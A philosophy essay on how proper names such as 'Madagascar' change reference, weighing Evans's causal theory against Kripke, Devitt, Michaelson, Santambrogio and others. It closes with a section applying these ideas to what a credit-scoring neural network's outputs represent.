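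Behaim's globe of 1492 might be a real example. If Pelliot is right about Polo, the information on the globe came largely from Mogadishu, but the description of a very large island off East Africa fits the real Madagascar better than it fits a port. With an independent measure of dominance, Evans could say that the name didn't yet refer to the island, however well the island fitted. Behaim's reactions would hardly settle the question, since he might have responded to the facts in several ways. But Evans wrote "entirely", which favours Noonan's reading, and an independent measure brings back Michaelson's question about where the weights come from.

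A second reply concerns what speakers must believe. According to Noonan, descriptivists hold that speakers must believe the name's bearer fits the description, or at least not be totally ignorant that it does. Evans requires only that the object be the source. A small child can talk about an aunt overseas without ever having thought about where the family's information about her comes from. The descriptivist can answer that the child would react in the right way if someone explained the facts, and that this shows an implicit grasp of the description. But this answer requires so little belief that the two theories barely differ in substance.

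Noonan's objection succeeds against Evans's claim that his account no longer relies on descriptions, at least if reactions define dominance. It weakens the explanation of reference change less. Evans and the causal descriptivist can both say that the reference of "Turnip" shifted because the information that mattered to the villagers came to depend on a different man.

Defining dominance by speakers' reactions also has problems. If being the dominant source just means that informed villagers would accept the hermit as Turnip, then it is circular to explain their acceptance by saying he is the dominant source. Reactions can also differ, as they did when researchers asked the public about Gödel and Schmidt, and a community that split evenly would have no dominant source. And the definition doesn't apply where there are no speakers to react, which matters for anyone who wants to use the theory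 on AI systems.

### The invented biography

Another objection is that the theory, though distinctive, picks the wrong person. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, imagines a reclusive young writer who writes the life story of an invented famous author and names him "J.D. Salinger", unaware that a real author has that name. An unscrupulous publisher issues the book as a true biography of the real Salinger, and it becomes a bestseller. Most readers had known Salinger only as the man who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*, and nearly everything they now believe about him comes from the fake biography.

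Yang argues that on Evans's theory these readers must be referring to the young writer, because he caused most of their beliefs. This is clearly wrong, because readers who discovered the truth would say they had been wrong about Salinger. Yang prefers Devitt's theory, on which the name has to lead back to people who perceived Salinger himself.

Evans has a good reply, which is that causing a belief isn't the same as being its source. A journalist may cause nearly everything that readers believe about a president, but those beliefs are still about the president. For Evans, an object is the source of beliefs only if its states and actions cause them and they carry information about it. Suppose the biography describes Salinger as a keen sailor. The young writer caused readers to believe this, but he would have done so whether or not he himself could sail. Readers have learned nothing about his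 life, so he isn't their source in this sense. The invented details have no such source, which leaves the real Salinger as the source of the one important thing that readers already knew.

In *How proper names refer*, Imogen Dickie proposes a related condition for all names. She holds that people take part in a practice of using a name for an object only if the ways that object could behave constrain how they use the name. García-Ramírez (2014), in *The Kind Membership Theory of Reference Fixing for Proper Names*, calls her objections to Evans's theory substantial, but her condition supports Evans here, because nothing the young writer might do in his own life would affect what readers say about "Salinger".

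Dickie discusses a similar case in *Descriptive names*. Scholars used the name "Geraint" for someone they knew through a description, and Edward Williams was the man who satisfied it. Given how the scholars formed their beliefs, those beliefs would have matched Williams's properties only by extraordinary luck. Dickie concludes that the beliefs weren't about him. The same reasoning applies to the young writer, whose life would match the invented life only by chance.

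The reply doesn't cover every version of the story. Suppose the writer based the biography on his own life, so that "Salinger's" childhood, illnesses and love affairs are really the writer's. Far more of the readers' beliefs would then carry information about the writer than about the real Salinger. Yet readers would still seem to be talking about the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* and getting his life wrong. Evans can say that readers care about Salinger only because of the novel, so their belief that he wrote it outweighs the rest, as the pasture did in the village. The best evidence that this belief has so much weight is that readers would respond to the truth by saying they had been wrong about Salinger. If that response is also what gives the belief its weight, Evans has avoided Yang's objection only by relying on the test that Noonan criticises.

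## Can other theories of names explain the shift?

Evans explained the shift by making a name's referent depend on where speakers' information currently comes from. Other philosophers have tried to explain it while keeping Kripke's idea that a name refers to whatever its causal chain leads back to. They have to say how a name's referent could change even though every speaker in the chain meant to keep it.

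### When a mistake becomes a habit

Kripke's own answer, in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), starts from a case of mistaken identity. Two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. Kripke holds that "Jones" still names Jones and never Smith, but that in some sense both people have referred to Smith. He calls Jones the semantic referent and Smith the speaker's referent.

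The semantic referent of a name is what the name refers to under the conventions of the speaker's language, and the speaker has a general intention to use the name for it. The speaker's referent is what the speaker wants to talk about on a particular occasion and believes to be the semantic referent. The two are usually the same. When they differ, a speaker who has said "Jones is raking the leaves" and learns of the mistake will normally take the remark back and admit that the person raking isn't Jones.

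Ramusio made a similar mistake when he identified Polo's "Magastar" with San Lorenzo. In Kripke's terms, San Lorenzo was his speaker's referent, while the name's semantic referent was still Mogadishu.

In a discussion published in 1974, which Noonan quotes, Kripke explains how a speaker's referent can become the name's referent. People keep using the name to talk about the island until the intention to do so becomes habitual and common in the community. This new general intention overrides the old one, and "tracing back the chain before this shift has occurred is illegitimate". Kripke thinks people normally keep a name's referent fixed because they use names to talk to each other, and anyone who changed the referent to suit their private beliefs would fail to communicate. Once everyone uses the name for the island, the same need to communicate gives people a reason to keep using it that way.

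Kripke doesn't say how common the new habit must be. Ramusio's readers could have prevented the shift if they had learned of his mistake early and stopped calling the island "Madagascar". A correction today would not undo the shift. People who hear that the name comes from "Mogadishu" don't conclude that they were wrong to call Madagascar an island.

Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, doubts that there are two kinds of reference here. If you mean to email Anna but email Ben by mistake, you have failed to email Anna, and there is no second sense of "email" in which you succeeded. Bianchi would likewise say that the two people intended to refer to Smith and failed. But he accepts that widespread failure of this kind would explain the shift as well as Kripke's account does, so his objection is more about what to call the mistake than about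 how it spreads.

Michael Dummett had a deeper objection, that Kripke's chain explains nothing. Speakers can intend to keep a name's referent and fail, so the intention alone isn't enough. If it must also succeed at every link, then each speaker refers to the same thing as the one before, and the last speaker refers to the same thing as the first. Dummett called this result "indisputably true; but hardly illuminating", since it follows from the meaning of "same" and the causal history adds nothing to it.

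Kripke replied that a link can partly succeed. A speaker may have two conflicting intentions and pass on only one of them. Ramusio meant to talk about both Polo's island and San Lorenzo, and a reader who cared only about the real island could have picked up the name for that island alone.

This is a good description of how a name can shift from one referent to another. It only partly answers Dummett, because Kripke also needs a way to tell which intention takes precedence without first looking at what the name ends up referring to. He mentions habit and what matters most in current communication, and admits that this is vague. Noonan points out that this vagueness is acceptable for Kripke, since he claimed to offer only a picture of reference. A theory would need a more precise account of which intention takes precedence.

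### Repeated contact with the island

Devitt avoids Dummett's objection by dropping the requirement that speakers intend to keep a name's referent. Dummett thought Kripke required this intention every time someone uses a name, not only when they learn it. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt calls Dummett the first person he knows of to misread Kripke in this way. Devitt's own theory doesn't require the intention even when someone learns a name, because people pick up names by a largely unconscious process.

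On this theory, grounding connects a name to its bearer. A speaker grounds a name in an object by using the name as a result of perceiving that object. Parents ground a baby's name when they introduce it, and relatives, teachers and friends ground it again when they use it in the child's presence. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt explains reference change by a change in the pattern of groundings. An occasional grounding in the wrong object, as when someone looks at Smith and says "Jones", has no effect. If such groundings become a pattern, the name's reference is indeterminate for a while and then changes.

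It is not obvious how this applies to the real history of "Madagascar". The sailors who first saw the island called it Saint Lawrence, so they grounded that name. But Devitt allows perception to fix a name's reference indirectly. Ramusio's thoughts about Saint Lawrence came originally from people who had seen the island, and later travellers could ground "Madagascar" directly because they already knew the name from geographers.

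The groundings in Mogadishu are more of a problem. The town's inhabitants kept using its name while looking at it. If "Madagascar" is a form of that name, these groundings must have far outnumbered the few that sixteenth-century Europeans made on the island, and the name should not have shifted when it did. Devitt could reply that only the groundings behind a particular community's use count. The European use had very few groundings in the town, since Polo knew it only by hearsay, so a small number on the island might have been enough to shift the name.

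How many would be enough? Michaelson objects that Devitt, like Evans, needs a voting scheme to answer this. The scheme must settle how far to discount earlier uses and how much extra weight to give to uses that come from seeing the object. A made-up example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose there are N earlier uses for the mainland, each with weight d, and n newer uses for the island, each with weight m. The island wins when

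m × n > d × N.

If there are 1,000 earlier uses and all uses count equally, the island becomes the dominant source after 1,001 newer uses. If earlier uses count for a tenth as much and newer ones count five times as much, it takes only 21. Devitt doesn't say which weights are right. He could answer that many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and that his period of indeterminacy already allows for this.

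Michaelson also thinks the theory makes the change too slow. If Dias and his crew had called the island "Madagascar" on sight, on Devitt's theory they could have used the name for months to plan and find their way around the island while everything they said with it was literally about the mainland. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the island would have been their speaker's referent all along, which is enough to explain how they understood each other.

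To reverse the shift, people who use "Madagascar" for the island would have to start using it regularly for something else they perceive, such as Mogadishu. Learning the name's history would not be enough, because reading about a town doesn't ground a name in it.

### A baptism that nobody noticed

Michaelson's own solution avoids weights by allowing events after an utterance to help determine what it refers to. Causal theorists have generally assumed that everything that determines an utterance's reference has happened by the time the speaker finishes. Michaelson points out that events often have features that depend on what happens later. His example is Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies", which was the first instance of scat only because other singers then took up the style.

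Michaelson treats the use of a name in the same way. Suppose a speaker mistakenly applies an old name to a new object. The mistake was an unintentional baptism if people later use the name routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions on the new object, and the mistake was the first significant step towards this. If no such practice develops, it was only a mistake. The causal theory survives because the chain behind today's use of the name ends at that baptism.

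This raises the question of who performed the baptism. Polo's book put "Madagascar" on the maps, but Polo had never seen the real island, had no other name for it and couldn't describe it well enough to single it out. If he baptised it, people could use a name for something none of them could think about. Michaelson therefore prefers Dias, who saw the island, in his simplified story. In the real history, the best candidate is whoever first identified Polo's island with Saint Lawrence, perhaps Ramusio or the maker of the early Portuguese chart.

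In one thought experiment, someone moves a sleeping hermit called Olop from Madagascar to an exact duplicate of the island on another planet. He notices nothing and goes on calling the place "Madagascar". Most philosophers think it would take Olop a long time to start referring to the duplicate, which makes it harder to explain why Dias would have referred to the island immediately. Michaelson's preferred answer is that both men take part in two naming practices at once. Each utterance refers to one place in the old practice and to another in the new one, and until the old practice ends or the speaker's attachment to it weakens, it is hard to say what the utterance refers to overall.

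Michaelson admits that he doesn't explain when an old practice dies, and argues that everyone who studies language change faces that question. But he has a similar difficulty with the start of the new practice, because he has to say when a use becomes routine and which early step was significant, and both are matters of degree. His account doesn't add up votes to find a name's referent, but it still has the vagueness that made the votes look arbitrary.

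On his view, a correction could have stopped a new practice from forming, and the mistake would then never have been a baptism. Once the practice exists, ending it would not undo the baptism, because speakers would only have stopped using a name that once referred to the island.

### One name or two?

In *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, Santambrogio denies that any name changed its referent. On this view, the old name kept its referent, and a new name that sounds the same came into use for the island. This agrees with the strict reading of Kripke, on which a name used for a new bearer is a new name.

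Santambrogio's argument starts with a pet aardvark called Napoleon. Its owner can truly say "Napoleon is not Napoleon", meaning that the aardvark isn't the emperor. It would be bizarre for a single name to change its referent halfway through the sentence, so there must be two names. He thinks the same holds for "Madagascar is not the island of Madagascar", which people can understand, and which is true if the first "Madagascar" is the old name for somewhere on the mainland.

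But the owner deliberately gave the aardvark a name, and nobody did this for the island. To show how a name can arise without a ceremony, Santambrogio alters the leaf-raking story so that only one of the two people is mistaken. One says that Jones is raking the leaves. The other sees that it is Smith but doesn't bother to correct her, and replies that Jones looks tired. Santambrogio argues that "Jones" is now a name for Smith between the two of them. He compares the first remark to an arrow that misses its target, and the reply to painting a new target where the arrow landed. The first remark was still false, because "Jones" was not yet a name for Smith when she made it.

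Santambrogio compares Polo to the mistaken speaker and Polo's first readers to the companion. The readers relied entirely on Polo and couldn't check what Africans called the place, so "Madagascar" became a name for the island as soon as the readers adopted it. He gives later groundings in the island the minor role of helping an existing name spread to more people.

This date is too early. Polo would have needed to have the real island in mind, but if Pelliot is right, he was passing on information about Mogadishu, so his readers could not have picked up from him an intention to refer to the island. The argument works better for Ramusio and his readers, because Ramusio did mean San Lorenzo. Even then, his readers differ from the companion in the story, who knew about the mistake and went along with it. Ramusio's readers thought they were using the name as Polo had, and they had Polo's chapter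 in front of them.

The argument from "Madagascar is not the island of Madagascar" is also weaker than the one about the aardvark, because both uses of "Napoleon" are current, while hardly anyone uses "Madagascar" for the mainland except to discuss the name's history. A historian can revive an old use of a word for a sentence without showing that there were always two words. Whether we count one name with two successive referents or two names with one each may be largely a matter of terminology. If there are two names, Evans's argument needs rewording, but a causal theorist still has to explain how the second came to refer to the island when nobody meant to introduce a new name.

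On Santambrogio's account, the old name never lost its referent, so there is no shift to reverse. The name for the island could fall out of use, and people could start using the old name again.

### Why does "Gödel" stay put?

An explanation of the shift must not predict shifts where none occur. Noonan asks why "Madagascar" came to refer to the island when, in Kripke's story of the stolen proof, "Gödel" doesn't come to refer to Schmidt. In both cases, people adopt a name and associate it with information that fits something other than its original bearer.

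John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited*, explains the difference by distinguishing *de re* from *de dicto* beliefs and intentions. A *de re* belief is about a particular thing, while a *de dicto* belief is about whatever fits a description. If you watch a burglar climb out of a window and believe that he is a thief, your belief is *de re*. If you only find the window broken and believe that whoever broke it is a thief, your belief is *de dicto*.

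As Noonan reports the argument, someone who has merely heard of the theorem is not acquainted with Schmidt and believes only that whoever proved it was called Gödel. Later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through other people, so they could have intentions about the island itself. These could outweigh their intention to follow earlier speakers.

Noonan replies that acquaintance isn't necessary. Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description, as the police could have done with "Jack the Ripper", so a new use could also start by accident through a description. This would happen if the intention to talk about whatever fits the description overrode the intention to follow other speakers.

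One of Evans's examples, which Santambrogio discusses, helps test this. Mathematicians find an old manuscript containing the name "Ibn Kahn" and take it to be the author's name, though it is the scribe's. They then discuss Ibn Kahn's theorems. When one of them says that Ibn Kahn uses a certain method of proof, this seems true of the author, so the name has shifted to a man they know only through his work.

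Burgess could say that they are indirectly acquainted with the author because they have read his proofs. But a logician who has studied the stolen proof is acquainted with Schmidt in the same way, and "Gödel" doesn't become Schmidt's name even for that logician. Acquaintance through someone's work can't be the whole explanation.

Devitt's theory offers a better explanation. In Kripke's story, many people met Gödel and called him "Gödel", but nobody met Schmidt and called him that. Almost nothing connects the mathematicians' use of "Ibn Kahn" to the scribe except his name on a page, so that name could shift to the author through much weaker links than "Gödel" would need to shift to Schmidt. But Devitt would have to count reading a man's proofs as the right kind of link, which stretches the idea of perceiving him.

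Noonan draws the more radical conclusion that the Gödel case is not a counterexample to the description theory. He thinks "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because speakers belong to a community, think of themselves as belonging to it and intend to follow its usage. Such speakers can therefore describe Gödel as the man other people call "Gödel", and this description fits the right man. Kripke could stipulate that the speaker has no such description, but Noonan thinks this would also remove whatever made the speaker refer to Gödel.

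That last step is doubtful. A speaker can belong to a community and follow its usage without having any view about doing so, just as people follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. Devitt also replies to causal descriptivists that if a name refers to Gödel because the speaker associates it with "whatever stands in the right causal relation to my use of this name", then Gödel stands in that relation to the speaker's use of the name, and the relation explains the reference without the description. Noonan has shown that Kripke needs to explain how communities keep a name's reference stable, but not that the explanation must consist of descriptions in speakers' minds.

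### The accounts on one timeline

"Madagascar is an island" is true if "Madagascar" refers to the island and false if it refers to Mogadishu, so the sentence shows where the theories disagree. The table shows what each theory implies about the sentence's truth when Ramusio uses it, when his readers use it over the next few decades, and when people use it today. For simplicity, we assume that Ramusio was the first to apply the name to the real island. In Santambrogio's row, Ramusio therefore takes the role that Santambrogio gives to Polo.

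| Account | Ramusio's first misuse | Mixed period | Settled use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke | False | False until the new habit is common enough, then true | True |
| Devitt | False | Indeterminate once groundings in the island form a pattern | True |
| Michaelson | True in the new practice, false in the old | The same, until the old practice dies | True |
| Santambrogio | False | True as soon as readers take up his use, because they have a new name | True |

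All four theories agree about how "Madagascar" is used today, so no survey of present-day speakers could decide between them. Burgess's sixteenth-century date for the decisive shift is also compatible with every row of the table.

People's reactions in the mixed period would be better evidence. If Ramusio's readers had learned about Mogadishu and said that San Lorenzo wasn't Madagascar after all, this would suggest that they were still using the old name and that Santambrogio's change comes too soon. Nobody can question those readers now, but researchers could try something similar on a small scale by teaching a group a name, introducing a mistake about its bearer, and revealing the truth to different members at different times. The results would show when people stop taking back what they said, but not what the name referred to before then, unless people's reactions determine what a name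 refers to.

No such experiment could test Michaelson's theory. Two histories could be identical until 1560. In the first, a scholar then exposes Ramusio's mistake and everyone drops the name. In the second, the name spreads. Kripke and Devitt must give the same verdict on what a reader said in 1559 in both histories. For Michaelson, the reader was repeating a mistake in the first history and helping to establish a new practice in the second. Nothing anyone could have recorded in 1559 would differ between the histories, so the choice between the theories depends on whether we can accept that later events affect what an earlier speaker said.

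Evans's village example tests Devitt's theory. The older villagers see the hermit every day and call him "Turnip", so they keep grounding the name in him. After enough years, Devitt's theory seems to imply that the name refers to the hermit even when the older villagers use it. Evans thinks it still refers to the youth. If real speakers in their position withdrew the name from the hermit when they learned he wasn't the youth, even after decades of daily contact, Devitt would have to explain why so many groundings had failed to change the name's reference.

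## Does requiring the right kind of thing stop a name from shifting?

A simple way to make names more stable would be to require each name to refer to a particular kind of thing, such as a person or a place. If "Turnip" had to name a person, it could never come to name a dog. Philosophers call a word for such a kind a sortal, so this requirement is a sortal constraint. A sortal specifies what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a barnyard, where nobody can say how many there are without knowing whether to count chickens, goats or legs.

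The main argument for including kinds in a causal theory of names concerns how a name attaches to one particular thing in the first place, not how its reference shifts.

### The qua problem

Devitt's favourite example is a cat called Nana. On his theory, someone grounded the name in her by looking at her and giving it to her. But the namer may have seen only her head for a moment as she peered round a corner. In seeing Nana, the namer was also in causal contact with part of her, the surface of her fur, a brief stage of her life (a "time-slice") and an example of her species. Causation alone doesn't settle which of these "Nana" names.

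Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem in 1983. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the question is what makes the namer name Nana as a whole cat rather than as something else. The namer surely intended to name the whole cat, but Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, explains why that intention doesn't answer the question. A causal theory is meant to explain how words and thoughts come to be about things, and the intention is already about something.

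In *Language and Reality* (1987), Devitt and Sterelny proposed that the namer must think of what they see under a suitable general term, such as "animal" or "material object". If the term doesn't apply to it, the naming fails. They admitted that this makes their theory partly descriptive. But as Raatikainen points out, the term is far too general to determine the referent. "Animal" fits billions of creatures, so it still takes perception to single out Nana. The requirement also applies only to people who ground a name. People who pick it up later can refer to its bearer even if they are wrong about what kind of thing it is, much as people who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

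This answer only moves the problem to the namer's word "animal". Something must also explain why that word refers to animals and not to their surfaces. Devitt later wondered whether the problem was "more for psychology than philosophy".

In 1992, Richard Miller tried to do without the general term. On his account, a thing's nature causes people to become able to recognise it, and the name attaches to whatever produced that ability. Someone who gets to know the cat Nana learns to think "Nana" when she appears, whether or not they could say what she is. Jutronić objects that the first kangaroo anyone named was also a marsupial, so the encounter can't determine which kind produced the ability. The objection is weaker for names than for words like "kangaroo". Nobody meets the same time-slice twice, so someone who recognises Nana on both Tuesday and Friday can't just be recognising one slice.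 Her face is harder to rule out because it is present on both days.

Penelope Maddy looked for an answer in the brain. She cited evidence that repeatedly seeing a triangle produces groups of neurons that respond to its corners, and later a larger group that responds to the whole figure. Whether someone has named the triangle or its corners would then depend on which groups were active when they gave the name.

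Goodman (2012), in *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, also thinks that perception can single out whole objects without help from a concept, and draws on research into attention and infant cognition. She argues that it must be able to, because someone who comes across a strange object can think "this is a fossil" and be wrong. If they could single out the object only by knowing what it was, that thought could never be false. *Singling Out Objects without Sortals* likewise rejects the premise that knowing which object something is requires knowing what sort of object it is.

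Goodman treats one puzzle separately. Melting a bronze statue of Socrates would destroy the statue but not the bronze, so some philosophers conclude that the statue and the bronze are two objects in the same place. If they are, looking can't determine which one someone has named. But this puzzle depends on a disputed view of what objects are, and it hardly arises for a cat seen round a corner. Perception is probably enough to fix what most names refer to, and if so, the qua problem is not a good reason to require a kind term.

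### The flowerpot

Cases where people are badly wrong about what they are naming give another reason for the requirement. Yang imagines a man who walks home past a neighbour's house every day and sees what he takes to be a black cat sitting outside. He names it "Trump" and tells his friends about it, but it is really a flowerpot. Yang argues that on Evans's theory "Trump" names the flowerpot, because the pot is the source of the man's beliefs. Yang thinks the name is empty, meaning that it refers to nothing, and that Devitt's theory can explain this because the man thought of the pot under the wrong kind term.

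Yang allows some mistakes about kind, accepting that "Trump" would still refer if the animal were a raccoon or a cougar. Goodman describes a rule that would permit this, under which a mistaken kind term can work if it implies a broader one that is correct. Someone who takes a dog for a duck has still thought of it as an animal. But "cat" also implies "material object", which is true of a flowerpot. Devitt and Sterelny give "material object" as an example of a suitable term, so their requirement might let the man name the pot after all. A defender could exclude "material object" as too general, but would then need a principled reason for stopping at "animal".

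It isn't clear that the name is empty anyway. If the man walked up to the pot, he might say "there is no Trump", but he might equally say "Trump is a flowerpot!" People disagree in the same way about a real impostor. James Hogue, a convicted thief aged 30, got into Princeton by posing as Alexi Indris-Santana, a self-taught 18-year-old. *Satan, Baalzebub, and Peter Geach* finds it at least as natural to say that Indris-Santana never existed as to say that he was Hogue. Everyone at Princeton believed Indris-Santana was a human being, and Hogue was one, so that name can't seem empty because of a mistake about kind. In both cases, the name may seem empty because so many of the beliefs associated with it are false.

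Yang's objection assumes that Evans had no requirement about kinds. Noonan and the University of Washington notes mention none in their accounts of the 1973 theory, which requires only that the referent be the dominant source. Devitt reports that in a later book, *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans held that nobody can think about an object without knowing which object it is. That condition would involve kinds if knowing which object it is required knowing its sort, but *Singling Out Objects without Sortals* rejects this premise. The condition is also about thought, and Sainsbury (2025) points out that Evans considered it easy to become able to refer to something by name. This doesn't show that Evans put a sortal constraint on names, so it is safer to treat one as an addition to his theory.

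### A kind that stays with the name

Devitt and Sterelny's requirement could do little to prevent shifts, because it doesn't apply to people who borrow a name. To keep a name from shifting to another kind of thing, the requirement would have to apply to each speaker who borrows it.

The philosopher Peter Geach defended such a view in 1957. He argued that "the same" means nothing unless it is short for a phrase like "the same man" or "the same river". Since using a name correctly means applying it to the same thing each time, he concluded that a kind must be part of the name's meaning. *Satan, Baalzebub, and Peter Geach* points out a gap in this argument. Each use of a name could pick out the same thing of some kind without the name specifying which kind.

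Kripke gave two counterexamples. A mathematician's wife overhears him muttering "Nancy" and wonders whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group, which is a kind of mathematical object. She seems able to use the name without knowing which. In the Bible story, Lot could have named his guests without realising they were angels rather than men.

A supporter of Geach can reply that the wife only partly understands the name. English speakers have to choose between "who" and "which", so asking about Nancy is somewhat awkward unless she knows whether Nancy is a person. This is a fair point, but it supports requiring only very broad kinds, such as person, place and thing. The case of Lot's guests requires a kind at least as broad, because "person" has to include angels. Kripke suggested that Geach should perhaps "stick to more cautious sortals".

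### Three effects of a constraint

There are at least two ways to add a sortal constraint to Evans's theory. A filter removes every source of the wrong kind and then picks the dominant one from those that remain. A veto picks the dominant source first but leaves the name without a referent if that source is of the wrong kind.

Requiring a name to refer to the right kind of thing doesn't prevent the shifts in Evans's best-known stories. The youth and the hermit are both men, as are Napoleon and his impostor, so the name can pass from one to the other and still refer to a person. Geach's view explains that the villagers were wrong to take the hermit for the same man as the youth, but it doesn't determine which man the name refers to once nobody is left who could notice the mistake.

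Suppose a bear lives over the hill, and the villagers glimpse it at dusk and take it for Turnip, home at last. After some years, the bear is the source of 80 per cent of what they associate with the name, weighted by importance, and the youth is the source of the rest. Without a constraint, "Turnip" now refers to the bear. If the name requires a person, the filter blocks the shift and the name still refers to the youth, whereas under the veto it refers to nothing. The filter gives the better answer if the villagers would say, on learning the truth, that Turnip never came back.

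A constraint can also speed up a shift. Suppose that at some point in the sixteenth century, 70 per cent of the information Europeans associated with "Madagascar" came from Mogadishu, making it the dominant source, and 30 per cent came from the real island. (These figures are invented too.) Requiring the name to refer to a place changes nothing, because both candidates are places. But Polo had described the town as an island, and if the name must refer to an island, Mogadishu is ruled out. The name then refers to the real island well before most of the information comes from there.

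The table applies both versions to each case. In every row except the last, the new candidate eventually becomes the dominant source.

| Name and new candidate | Required kind | Filter | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turnip", hermit | Person | Shift goes ahead | Shift goes ahead |
| "Turnip", bear | Person | Shift blocked | Name becomes empty |
| "Madagascar", island | Place | Shift goes ahead | Shift goes ahead |
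| "Madagascar", island | Island | Shift happens sooner | Name is empty until the island dominates |
| "Madagascar", island | Town | Shift blocked | Name becomes empty |
| "Santa Claus", fictional character | Person | Saint keeps the name if he is still a source | Name is empty if the saint no longer dominates |

The "town" row counts against any constraint that stays fixed from a name's introduction. People in Mogadishu used the name for a town. If the name still had to refer to a town, "Madagascar" would today refer either to Mogadishu or to nothing, but it plainly refers to the island. A constraint strong enough to block this shift therefore gives the wrong present meaning, as the simple causal theory does.

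### Santa Claus

Kripke gave "Santa Claus" as an example of a name that shifted from something real, Saint Nicholas, to something fictional. The name has always met a requirement that speakers think of its bearer as a person, since children think of Santa as a man. It's less clear whether it has always met a requirement that the bearer actually be a person, because philosophers disagree about what fictional characters are. Some think they are real but abstract things that storytellers create, as composers create symphonies. On that view, the name shifted from a person to an abstract thing, so the second requirement didn't prevent the shift.

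Others hold that there is no Santa, so the name has lost its bearer without gaining a new one. The veto fits this view well, but the filter doesn't. If even one part of the story, such as the gifts, still comes from the saint, he may be the only person among the name's sources, and the filter would then make children refer to a fourth-century bishop when they talk about Santa.

Yang suggests that on Evans's theory a fictional name might refer to the author who invented the character. If that could happen, requiring the name to refer to a person would not prevent it, because authors are people.

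### How narrow should the kind be?

A broad kind tolerates mistakes but blocks few shifts. "Place" would have allowed for Polo's error about Mogadishu, so it couldn't have kept the name from moving to the island. A narrow kind blocks more shifts, but a small mistake by the namer can leave the name empty or attach it to the wrong thing. To keep "Turnip" from passing to the hermit, the kind would have to be something like "person born in this village". That is already a good part of a description of the youth, and it would bring back the description theory's trouble with error, since the name could not be his if he had been born elsewhere.

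Some narrow kinds are also unsuitable because a thing can leave them without ceasing to exist. Goodman distinguishes these from permanent kinds, which a thing belongs to for as long as it exists. A puppy grows up without ceasing to exist, so a dog's name can't require its bearer to be a puppy. "Island" seems similar, since a fall in sea level could join Madagascar to Africa without destroying the land or leaving its name without a referent. Restricting constraints to permanent kinds still doesn't settle how broad the constraints should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who believe in such kinds disagree about whether they are general, like "animal", or specific, like "dog".

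The constraint could instead follow what speakers currently believe about the bearer's kind. This fits "Madagascar" much better, because Europeans thought of its bearer as an island before anyone applied the name to the real island. But such a constraint stops a name from shifting only until speakers mistake the bearer's kind. Later generations in the bear's village might hear that Turnip growls and sleeps all winter, and come to think of Turnip as an animal. The constraint would then require an animal rather than a person, and the name could pass to the bear.

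Someone who wants to keep the constraint fixed can reply that a name never crosses from one kind to another, because the later use is a new name with its own constraint. This follows naturally from Geach's view. If "town" was part of the old name's meaning, a word for an island must have a different meaning, even if it sounds the same. But then no case could count against the constraint, since any apparent violation would be a new name. The constraint also wouldn't have kept sixteenth-century readers talking about Mogadishu. They would have started using the new name without noticing, and believed they were still talking about the place in Polo's book.

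## Can training history fix what an AI system represents?

Evans could look for a name's dominant source by asking how its users would react to the facts. A credit-scoring program has no such reactions, and neither the program nor the algorithm that trained it intended to keep a word's meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024; first published 2021) ask how much of Kripke's and Evans's theories applies to systems without such reactions or intentions. Mahant explains in a review that they start from the premise that a neural network's outputs seem to have the same content as the human sentences they resemble, and ask how the outputs could have it. They try out several theories and endorse none of them.

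### How "high risk" gets its meaning

Their main example is SmartCredit, a neural network that helps a bank assess loan applicants. Its developers train it on the records of past borrowers, each with a label such as "high risk". A woman called Lucie then applies for a loan, and the screen shows "Lucie is high risk".

The loan officer takes this to mean that Lucie may well not repay. The English words on the screen don't prove that the output means this, since a programmer could have made the same network display any words. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever point out that a system might be using human words to express contents of its own.

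A description theory is hard to apply here, because SmartCredit may have no beliefs about what credit risk is. Kripke's picture requires less knowledge, since speakers can use "gold" to refer to gold without knowing any chemistry. Cappelen and Dever use "anchoring" for the step that first ties a representation to what it is about. People anchor a name by seeing something and intending to name it. SmartCredit does neither, so Cappelen and Dever drop the details specific to humans and keep the structure. Training on labelled borrowers does for SmartCredit what introducing the word with samples does for "gold".

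But the labels could tie the output either to the property that the borrowers labelled "high risk" have in common or to the property that the labeller meant by "high risk". These are usually the same, but Cappelen and Dever give two cases in which they differ.

Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 borrowers as high risk, three of them by mistake. The 1,000 don't all share the property of being high risk, but they might share some other feature, such as having recently moved house. If SmartCredit's output refers to whatever they all share, then it detects people who have recently moved, and the three labels weren't mistakes after all. On this view, a labelling error could never teach the system something false, because it would change what the system represents.

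It would be more sensible to look for the property that most of the borrowers share. A few pieces of fool's gold among the original samples wouldn't have changed what "gold" refers to, and 997 out of 1,000 borrowers is a similarly clear majority. But if 300 of the labels were wrong and all 1,000 borrowers had recently moved, it would be much less clear which property the output referred to. Michaelson's problem for Evans and Devitt, how to weigh competing causal sources, would then apply to SmartCredit too. The problem doesn't arise if the labeller's meaning determines the reference, because the labeller meant "high risk" and the wrong labels are simply errors, however many there are.

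In the other case, a bank trains its network on invented records, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy. Invented people never repay or default on a loan, so they can't share a real level of credit risk. They share only a pattern in their records, such as a low income and large debts. The labeller's meaning again gives the more natural answer, that the output is about credit risk. This is slightly odd for a causal theory, because no risky borrower has affected the training. The network is connected to real borrowers through the labeller, who learned the phrase "high risk" from other people.

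One drawback of relying on the labeller's meaning is that the training data hardly matter. Suppose a clerk accidentally swaps the two sets of labels, so that the finished network displays "high risk" for the safest applicants. If the labeller's meaning determines what the output means, it still means "high risk" and is nearly always false, but if the shared property does, it means "low risk" and is nearly always true. A loan officer who discovered the swap would probably say that the system had it backwards, which fits the labeller's meaning. But the officer could still use the system by reading each output in reverse.

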